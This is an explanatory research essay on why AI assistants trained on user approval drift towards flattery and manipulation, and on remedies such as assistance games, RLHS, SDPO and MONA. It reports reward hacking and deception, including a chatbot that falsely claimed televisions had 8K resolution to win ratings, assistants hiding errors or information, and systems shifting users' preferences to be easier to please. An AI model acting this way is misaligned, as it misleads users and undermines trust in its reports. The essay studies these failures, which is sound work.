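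The initial standard doesn't even guarantee that the assistant leaves a person's preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, and he will hate it. The assistant will still encourage him to write, because his earlier self wanted that.

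They examine eight standards in all. The other five have problems too:

| What the assistant could go by | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| the preferences the user would have developed without it | It can't aim to improve on them, which is the purpose of a tutor or therapist. |
| her preferences at each step, with no influence on them allowed | Doing nothing is often the only option left. |
| her preferences at the current step, ignoring all later ones | It plans badly, and can still favour clickbait that she enjoys now and resents later. |
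| one set of preferences chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose, and serving those preferences can still change her, as with the poet. |
| only what every self she could become would prefer to inaction | Often nothing qualifies, as in Bob's case. |

The last of these standards never leaves any version of the user worse off than if the assistant had done nothing, but it would also forbid much that people value. If the AI in Bob's example showed him statistics lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and he dreaded them at first but later enjoyed them, the table of rewards would be the same, so the standard would forbid the lessons too. Whether the influence is acceptable depends on facts about conspiracy theories and statistics that the rewards leave out. These simple examples were chosen to show that each standard can fail, so they don't indicate how often it would fail with real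 users.

OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to give long-term satisfaction more weight should help people like Anna, whose satisfaction falls when the grade arrives. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But looking further ahead could make matters worse for people like Beth. For a class of simple cases in which a user's preferences can change once and never change back, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system going by her preferences at each step will choose to change them if she is easier to satisfy afterwards, on average, and the system looks far enough ahead. An assistant that lasts for years has more time to make up for any satisfaction lost while persuading someone to expect less.

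### Coming back without approving of the habit

Carla's evenings pose a different problem, because nobody has changed what she wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such users to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that she loves crisps will refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will move it out of reach. Like the host, the online platform in their model tries to make people happy, but it observes only how long its users stay.

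In the model, each user has two ways of deciding. An impulsive self carries on whenever the last item was tempting, without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, taking into account how the impulsive one will behave. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
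- W is the value of whatever else the user could do with that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self to carry on, which the researchers call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that she gets nothing from the items and loses W on each one until the impulsive self lets go, which takes p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

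average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit, and both are zero. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. The platform might then see the following:

| What the platform offers | q | p | Average length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
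| Content that is harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Content that is harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Anything beyond that | 0.8 | above 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees visits lasting eight items cannot tell from their length whether the user gains more than before or less than half as much. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, engagement will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest visits always gives the user zero benefit.

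Tempting content can be good for people, because what tempts the impulsive self may also be worth more to the reflective one. Suppose every increase in p raises v by the same amount. With the numbers above, the benefit grows from 5 to about 6.5 as p rises to 0.55, and then falls. Visits keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.9, where the benefit is again zero. In this case, moderate growth in engagement would make users better off, and a platform would go wrong only by pushing for the maximum.

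The model describes feeds of posts and videos, and the researchers derive its results without measuring how much real users benefit. In a chat, unlike a feed, the user has to write the next message, though an assistant that ends each reply with a tempting offer makes that easier. Something like Carla's situation does occur with assistants, since some of the users whom Sharma and colleagues classed as heavily reliant on Claude kept returning after saying that they meant to act independently. Other users who return just as often may be glad of the help.

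### The case for taking users at their word

If a developer responded to this by deciding what is good for users and ignoring what they say they like, it would be overriding their choices for their own good, which is paternalism. The developer could easily be wrong, because it knows little about their lives. An assistant that criticises everyone who describes a quarrel would harm people who were in the right, including some who are being mistreated and already blame themselves.

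Several of these researchers share the worry. Sharma and colleagues write that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own may disempower her, even if it means well. They also distinguish disempowerment from deference. People reasonably rely on doctors, and someone who asks an assistant what to do may have decided that this is the best use of her time. Users may rate such conversations highly because they have a lasting wish to hand over some decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self as the real one, but they present this as a perspective they have chosen, and a person could also regret having been too sensible.

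People also don't simply do what an assistant tells them. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. An assistant is also often right to agree with a user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that when people ask for general advice, endorsing their plans isn't always harmful.

Most satisfied users may well be better off. In the study of Claude, software development made up about 40 percent of use and rarely raised concerns, and even among conversations about relationships, about 92 percent had at most a mild potential for disempowerment. Suppose users rate all of these relationship conversations equally often, and give a thumbs-up 90 percent of the time when the potential is moderate or severe and 80 percent of the time otherwise (both rates are invented). Only about 9 percent of the thumbs-up would come from the riskier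 conversations. A conversation without warning signs hasn't necessarily helped anyone, but a developer who dismissed all approval would discard a lot of good evidence.

With the same invented numbers, approval is still a risky target for training, because training depends on which replies get more approval than others, and here the riskier ones get 10 points more. Approval can therefore be a reasonable sign that users are well served today and become a worse one once a model has learned to maximise it.

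Respecting a user's choices can mean refusing what she asks for in the moment. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, though on her own instructions, while complying would make those instructions worthless. Such a rule is easier to defend than one a developer imposes, because Alice chose it and can say in advance how firmly the assistant should hold her to it.

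An assistant can also inform people without overriding them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. An assistant could describe how the friend may have seen the quarrel and leave the user to decide whether to apologise.

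## Does it help to treat the user as a partner whose goal is unknown?

Training an assistant on users' approval teaches it to seek approval. One proposed remedy is an *assistance game*, in which the assistant's reward depends on what the user wants, but the assistant isn't told what that is. It uses the user's reactions only as evidence of what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define such a game for a person and a robot. They point out that the robot shouldn't just copy the person's reward. If it learns from watching people that they want coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee instead of wanting some itself.

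The two players act in a shared world with states s. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. At the start, chance picks θ from a distribution that both players know, and only the person sees the result. At each step, both players see the state and act. If the person's action is u and the assistant's is a, both get the same reward:

R(s, u, a; θ)

The assistant's policy can depend on the states and actions so far, but not on θ. The best pair of policies, one for each player, has the highest expected total reward:

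J(π_user, π_assistant) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · R(sₜ, uₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

In the essay example, s is the essay and the conversation so far, u is the student's message, and θ is what she wants from the review. Her message can affect the reward directly because writing it takes her time, but a "thank you" does not in itself add to the reward.

### The user returns to the environment

An assistance game models the user as a second player. If she follows a fixed policy, sending message u with probability π_user(u | s, θ), then for the assistant the game is an ordinary POMDP with the user inside the environment. The hidden part of the state is her goal, θ, and her messages are observations. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Shah and colleagues (2020). After each message, the assistant updates its belief about θ by the same calculation used to treat "Hm, ok" as evidence.

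Unlike in training on approval, the reward now depends on θ and on what happens to the essay. Her reaction matters mainly because it changes the assistant's belief.

Fixing the user's policy leaves out teaching, which is one thing partners do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

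Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to act this way infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own items by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

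Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour to teach. Similarly, a chatbot user who knows that her reactions train the assistant might give a decent answer a thumbs-down to discourage a bad habit. An assistant that treated every reaction as a simple rating of the answer would wrongly infer that she thought the answer was bad.

Finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator chooses both policies. With 1,000 possible states and three goals, the POMDP has 3,000 hidden states, and the assistant only needs to track the current state and its belief about θ. But this assumes that the person and the assistant agreed on a plan before the person learned her goal, which a student who opens a chat window hasn't done.

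### What a "thank you" is worth

Suppose that 70 percent of students who ask for a review want a better essay and the rest want reassurance. The assistant can criticise the essay or praise it. With invented numbers, the possibilities are:

| | Wants a better essay (70%) | Wants reassurance (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of criticism | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| True reward of praise | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
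| Chance of "thanks" after criticism | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| Chance of "thanks" after praise | 80% | 90% | 83% |

Users thank the assistant twice as often for praise as for criticism, so an assistant trained to maximise thanks will praise the essay. In the assistance game, the assistant will criticise the essay, because criticism has the higher expected true reward.

The assistant also can't expect flattery to shift its belief in a convenient direction. If it praises the essay and the student thanks it, the probability that she wants a better essay falls only from 70 to 67 percent, since most students say thanks after praise whatever they want. If she doesn't thank it, the probability rises to 82 percent. Weighted by how often each happens, the two results average exactly 70 percent. The average equals the starting probability for any action, provided that the assistant's model of her reactions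 is correct. Thanks after criticism would be more informative, raising the probability to 85 percent.

The argument depends heavily on the 80 percent in the table. Suppose the assistant assumes that students who want a better essay recognize empty praise and give thanks for it only 10 percent of the time, rather than 80. If it praises two paragraphs and the student thanks it both times, it becomes 97 percent sure that she wants reassurance, when it should be only 35 percent sure. From then on, it praises everything, and each "thank you" seems to confirm its belief.

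The assistant would have little chance of noticing the mistake, because students who want a better essay thank it for praise 80 percent of the time, close to the 90 percent its model predicts for students who want reassurance. More reactions of the same kind can't reliably correct the model, because behaviour alone doesn't separate preferences from errors. The assistance game therefore removes the reward for flattery only to the extent that someone has supplied a good model of how people respond to flattery.

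The standard game also assumes that θ never changes. An assistant that persuades Beth to stop wanting criticism gains nothing, because its reward still depends on the goal she started with. That protects her from this kind of manipulation, but it is equivalent to the initial-preferences standard that Carroll and colleagues examined, and it carries the same risk of lock-in.

### When the assistant misunderstands the user

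Some users are still finding out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who learn by trial and error which of several options is best, while an assistant helps them choose. When the assistant had the right model of how they learned, it improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. When it assumed that they already knew the best option and made only occasional mistakes, the results could be worse than with no assistant. A student who is new to essay writing may ask for the wrong kind of help at first, and an assistant that treats her early requests as settled preferences would hold her back.

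Du, Tiomkin and colleagues give an example in which a robot wrongly infers that a person wants to go through door B. They propose that the robot instead increase her *empowerment*, roughly her ability to bring about different outcomes, without guessing her goal. The robot then opens doors B and C. It leaves door A shut because she can't fit through it, and door D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

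A writing assistant could do something similar by putting language corrections and comments on the argument in separate lists, so that the student can use either. This is harder when the options conflict, as when a student who wants reassurance may not want to see the criticism at all.

### When an assistant with the right goal hides information

The 2016 game also assumes that both players see the whole state of the world, so it doesn't cover the student who can't see which of her references the assistant opened. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player may see only part of what happens.

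One of their examples resembles the hidden installation error from Lang and colleagues. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and this succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The assistant's best policy is therefore to reveal the errors that training on ratings could reward it for hiding.

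But an assistant that shares the user's goal can also have reasons to hide information from her. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation interference* if it gives the user less information than another action with the same effects on the world. They identify three situations in which such interference can help the user.

An assistant may hide options from a user because it has no other way to tell her what it knows. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA and six appear, of which only two work with her other software. Only the assistant knows which two. If she picks at random from the full list, she succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four that don't work, she always succeeds. It has no reason to remove them if it can tell her which versions work.

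If the user knows that the assistant always filters the list this way, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't withhold information in this broader sense that considers its whole policy. They avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the policy can still form accurate beliefs. But Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic. A user who doesn't know about the filter could wrongly conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

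An assistant may also hide information to learn what the user prefers. In another example, a user chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and only a little about the brand of its main processor. When neither computer is built for graphics processors, her choice reveals only the minor preference. The assistant can make one of them look as if it were, so that her choice reveals her stronger preference, which matters for the later jobs the assistant will schedule for her.

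This experiment on the user becomes unnecessary if she can state her preference. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the user and assistant can communicate without effort or limit, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even if the user takes what she sees at face value and picks what she likes. Communication from the assistant to the user isn't enough, because the user has the missing information. Chat lets both communicate, but reading and writing messages takes effort, and people can misunderstand them. The researchers therefore expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

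Communication doesn't remove the third reason, which is that the user makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page shows which setting is better and by how much, and a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses by the formula for noisy choices that Jeon and colleagues use. With β = 1, the results are:

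| What she reads | What she compares | Chance of the better choice | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, small difference | 1 and 0 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 and 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Summary | 4 and 0, on average | 98% | 3.93 |

The two manual cases average 3.86, slightly less than the figure for the summary. The paper's explanation is that a long page is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include the page's length. The summary does better because people in this model choose carelessly when they know little is at stake, and the summary hides that fact from them. Real users would benefit in the same way only if they make this kind of mistake.

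Emmons and colleagues built a shopping game with a simulated user and varied how erratically she chose among five products. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of them, which made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding so many products wasted what she knew. An assistant that underestimated its user could therefore take over decisions she would have made better herself.

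These results make it harder to judge an assistant by what it leaves out. An assistant that searches the web and returns only a summary may be sparing the user irrelevant pages or hiding a bad source, and she can't tell which from the summary. The researchers suggest that assistants could tell the user when they withhold something and let her override that decision.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

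For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings, with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger one, based on the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible house plans. The person sees the plan as a transparent overlay, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Each correct block placed or removed earns 1 point and each mistake loses 1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

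An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so the rewards mainly taught it to stop building. The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

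The AssistanceZero method separates estimating the person's goal from choosing actions. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house and predicts what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and chooses an action that leads to good results on average. The method is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go.

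The researchers compared it with two other assistants. One predicted the person's next actions, much as a code-completion tool does. They trained the other further to imitate a human expert assistant, which corresponds to the first stage of RLHF. All three worked with a simulated person on new houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed | Share of house built by assistant |
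|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then tested the assistants. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They were told nothing about the assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

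Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it builds the walls too high and the person removes a single block. The assistant infers from this correction how high the person wants the walls, and removes the other extra blocks. A program trained only to avoid such corrections might instead have learned to build less.

The assistant's performance in the experiment also depended heavily on the model of the person used to train it. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models, six of them using 18 recorded sessions with five people. The other two only tried to maximise the reward, and one of these approximated the formula for noisy choices. These two models completed about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 percent. Assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with the other simulated people. The best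 assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players, and those models completed about 26 percent of a house in three minutes.

The comparison leaves out RLHF, because the researchers thought that people couldn't sensibly judge single actions such as moving left. The imitating assistant also learned from only nine sessions of expert help, although it started from a model trained on 10,000 simulated sessions. The results therefore show that assistance games can work at this scale, but not that they beat training on human feedback. The Minecraft task also lacks the central difficulty of conversation, since the researchers had the plan of every house and could calculate the true reward exactly.

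Real users also adapt to an assistant, which a fixed model of the user can't capture. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games that the same two players repeat many times. In one version, the value of an assistant's policy is the reward a user with a given goal would get from her best response to it. If "be brutal" always produced criticism and "is it ready?" always produced reassurance, a student with either goal could get what she wanted by choosing the right words.

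The researchers measure how far the total reward falls short of what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. They say their algorithms are the first that provably learn efficiently in repeated assistance games. But a new user won't know which words produce which response, so assuming a best possible response may be too generous to the assistant.

### Training a language model to ask first

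RLHF usually compares single replies, which discourages clarifying questions. In the earlier example, a judge who scores only the next reply would give a question no credit because it contains no review, even though asking it would be worth the extra turn.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could instead train a language model by treating each whole conversation as an assistance game. The messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. For θ, developers would collect written descriptions of tasks that people might want done. One language model would play a user who has one of these tasks, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, especially about tasks too complicated to explain in a message or two.

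A question would increase the reward only if the answer led to a better result, so asking would not need a separate bonus like the curiosity reward that Wan and colleagues tested on simulated students. Composer would also lose the advantage it gained from asking instead of making risky edits, because postponing the work forever would leave the task undone.

The assistant would also gain less by deceiving the simulated user, because the judge knows the task. For programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the user can't see, so the assistant would benefit from finding bugs that she would miss. Developers could apply the same idea to the student's references by planting errors in them and rewarding the assistant for each one it found, so that just saying "All references checked" would earn no reward.

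The difficult parts of this proposal are writing the descriptions and judging the answers. Hidden tests can show whether a program works, but a language model that judges an essay review may itself rate a persuasive answer above a correct one. The descriptions also have to include what users leave unsaid, or the assistant will learn that asking questions doesn't help.

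## How can developers learn from users without rewarding what merely pleases them?

Developers rarely have a written description of what a user wants, but they often have her next message. If a student responds to comments on her essay with "you skipped my second paragraph", the developer learns what was missing, whereas "thanks, perfect" reveals little about the comments. Several training methods therefore use corrections and requests instead of approval. Others change which feedback counts, when users give it, or how far ahead the assistant can plan for reward. Filtering out harmful examples, mixing in safety data and testing before release do not remove the reward for pleasing users. Neither does ImplicitRM, which only estimates more accurately who was pleased.

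### Learning from requests and complaints

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) present Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 26.5 percent repeated an earlier request with some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?", and only 1.25 percent expressed praise.

RLHI uses such messages to make *user-guided rewrites*. A language model first summarises the user's earlier conversations in a *persona*, such as "prefers concrete suggestions to general remarks". It then revises the disappointing answer, using the user's next message as guidance. RLHI discards the rewrite if a reward model, also given the persona, scores it below the original, and another filter removes low-quality examples. DPO then trains the assistant to favour the rewrite over the original answer, given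 the persona and the conversation up to the original request. The assistant should learn to give the improved answer without needing the follow-up message.

Many requests get no useful follow-up, so RLHI also uses *user-based rewards*. The assistant writes 64 answers to a request, and the reward model scores each one based on the user's persona. DPO then trains the assistant to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

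The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They used OpenAI's o3 to infer the preferences of 100 users from their earlier conversations, then to compare the Llama model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers.

| Training | Comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% |
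| User-based rewards | 51.3% |

Most of RLHI's improvement didn't depend on the individual user. Rewrites made without the user's feedback gained 13.8 of the 19.5 points, and rewards that ignored the user's persona gained 15.4 of 18.8. Quality filtering mattered more. In a separate comparison, user-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points with it and only 2.5 without it. A general-purpose reward model therefore determines much of what RLHI learns from users, and flattering rewrites will pass the filter if that model gives them high scores.

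Ten people also made 50 comparisons each and preferred the two RLHI models' answers to the untrained Llama's in 72.6 and 74.0 percent of cases. These comparisons didn't test whether users' feedback had added anything, and the ten people were judging on behalf of users they didn't know. The training data was also flawed because Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's but kept the follow-ups users had written to ChatGPT, so a request for more detail could follow an answer that was already detailed.

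*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on users' dissatisfaction, without a reward model. Its data come from WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled users' reactions. About 12 percent of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5 percent satisfaction. The model first trains on 491 cases in which a revised answer satisfied a previously dissatisfied user. In each later round, it reads a complaint and writes a new answer, and DPO trains it to favour this answer over the one that drew the complaint. The updated model writes the new answers for the next round.

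Nobody checks that the new answer is better. The method relies on the current model usually outperforming the ChatGPT version that disappointed the user, which is plausible because many of the disappointing answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

DRIFT raised the WildBench score of a model with 7 billion weights from 48.7 to 51.7. Two other self-training methods did worse. One of them, SPIN, trains the model to imitate answers that satisfied users, and the model's score fell to 37.9 after two rounds. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers against a reference model's, DRIFT raised the win rate from 37.7 to 46.6 percent. Corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, the win rate rose only from 39.7 to 42.7 percent, and the 491 starting examples had already produced most of that gain.

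It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from users. When the researchers repeated the experiment using answers scored by GPT-4 and no real complaints, the WildBench gains were similar. Hiding the complaint from the model while it wrote new answers also made little difference. DRIFT may work largely by steering a model away from an older model's answers. Rejecting randomly chosen ChatGPT answers instead of disliked ones would test this.

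### Scoring an answer word by word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't generate a new answer at all. Their method, SDPO, goes through the recorded answer token by token and calculates how likely the model finds each token with and without the user's next message in the prompt. For token yᵢ, after conversation x and before the user's message o, the score is

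Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she asked for one word. Suppose the complaint leaves the probability of "YES" unchanged but lowers the probability of continuing after it from 0.60 to 0.05. "YES" then scores 0 and the continuation scores log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training discourages only the continuation, which caused the complaint.

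The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. They used GPT-4 Turbo to judge responses on AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 to judge responses to a set of hard prompts, mostly about mathematics and programming. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including a version trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

| Training data | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Hard prompts |
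|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 14.0 |
| Conversations selected for feedback | 51.9 | 15.5 |
| Randomly chosen conversations | 50.7 | 13.4 |

A smaller Qwen model improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. When it was instead trained to imitate the recorded ChatGPT answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so SDPO was doing something other than copying those answers.

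SDPO can also adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85 percent of comparisons. It switched to the opposite style when the researchers reversed the user's preferences. One language model both played the user and judged the comparisons, with instructions to ignore factual correctness. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

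They also try to connect SDPO to the user's hidden reward. They assume that the user chooses her reply by a version of the formula for noisy choices, and that the model takes the reply into account exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The average score of a whole answer y is then

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Here r is the answer's value to the user and Z is a normalising term. The researchers interpret this as implicitly maximising r, but Z depends on the answer too. If everything that could follow a particular answer became 5 points more valuable, r and log Z would both rise by 5, and the score would stay the same. So even under these idealised assumptions, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

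Learning from complaints removes some of the reward for trying to get users to say thanks, as Meta's chatbot did with its repeated goodbyes. But a student who can't spot a wrong date won't complain about it. Users also complain about honest answers. If the simulated customers in the booking experiment had objected to hearing about an error, DRIFT would have marked the honest message as the one to avoid.

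### Deciding which feedback should change the model

A correction can also be right for one user and wrong for the next. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe for four, gets one for two, and replies, "That's only enough for two, and make it vegan. Also, what's the capital of Peru?" A vegan recipe may not suit the next user. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes SLIFT, which splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original request.

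| Part of the message | Label | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| "only enough for two" | *Fix*: any valid answer had to meet this requirement | serve the number requested by default |
| "make it vegan" | *Spec*: a valid answer could meet this wish or not | suggest it only where it seems to apply |
| the capital of Peru | *Null*: nothing here shows how to improve the answer | nothing |

SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same language model. The Generalist learns from the Fix parts, using a variant of SDPO, and writes the default answer. The Specialist learns from the Spec parts. It reads the request and the default answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a change. It doesn't receive the user's history, so it can't tailor an answer to a vegan unless the request gives a clue that the user is one.

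Of the parts extracted from real feedback for Qwen3-8B, only 19 percent were Fix, 43 percent were Spec and 38 percent were Null. Training on every message in the same way would therefore turn many optional wishes into default behavior.

On MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while ordinary SDPO reached 49.6. The gains from real feedback were smaller. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by 3.8 points on an instruction-following test and 2.5 points on AlpacaEval. Its win rate over the recorded answers rose by only 1.1 points, and the judge was a model trained to predict users' satisfaction, so even this gain is in apparent satisfaction.

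The separation helped. When Li and colleagues sent both Fix and Spec parts to the Generalist, the larger model's AlpacaEval score fell from 66.4 to 64.6. When they trained the Specialist only on cases that needed a change, its score for following instructions fell from 69.7 to 57.6, apparently because it kept altering answers that were already right.

The difference between real and simulated feedback is also a reason for caution about the other results. A language model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, supported and possible to act on. Simulated users' feedback met all four criteria in 97 percent of tasks, compared with 50 percent for real users. Matching the two sets by type of task barely narrowed the gap.

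SLIFT mainly addresses the problem of applying one person's wishes to everyone. It still relies on the language model to recognise valid corrections. If a student insists that a correct treaty date is wrong and the model doesn't detect the error, her mistake could become a Fix.

### Asking again once the consequences are known

A rating given after the grade would have revealed Anna's problem. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also places the rating after the consequences, but simulates those consequences to avoid the delay and the harm of letting real people make bad decisions.

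They built an online shop in which a chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. A simulated customer asks questions, decides what to buy and rates the service. In ordinary training, she rates it straight after the conversation. In RLHS, she first learns whether the product meets her requirement. The researchers measured true usefulness as follows:

- 0 if she buys nothing
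- −1 if the product doesn't meet her requirement
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, if it does

A customer who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,200 therefore gets 0.8.

A Llama 2 chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers and mislead them. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true usefulness fell to −0.71. When one customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it. When the chatbot was instead trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, its average rating was 0.41 and its true usefulness was 0.18. A chatbot trained this way admitted that none of the televisions was suitable.

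The researchers then tested Llama 3 chatbots with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, read prepared answers from one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
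| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who compared them by asking users at the end of the conversation would have seen no reason to prefer the useful one.

The method works because the simulated outcome can be independent of what the assistant said. Praising a television makes a customer expect more from it, but doesn't change its resolution. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. When the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes, true usefulness was still positive, at 0.12.

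A simulation has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues prove that cutting off later consequences matters less the longer it runs. After N steps, the omitted part can change a comparison by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and these differ by 1, the limit is about 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that the person judges what she sees by the right standard. It covers Anna but not Beth, whose standard the assistant has changed.

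In the shop, the simulator also knew which televisions had which features. An essay assistant would need a simulator that could predict the grade, or what the student would learn from the comments. Customers who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot could wrongly tell someone that no product was suitable and she would not find out.

### Removing the reward for long plans

An assistant can also gain approval over several steps, for example by lowering a student's expectations now so that she is easier to please later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training that removes the incentive for such plans even when nobody can recognise them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses only

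r_MONA = r_now + r_approval

Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

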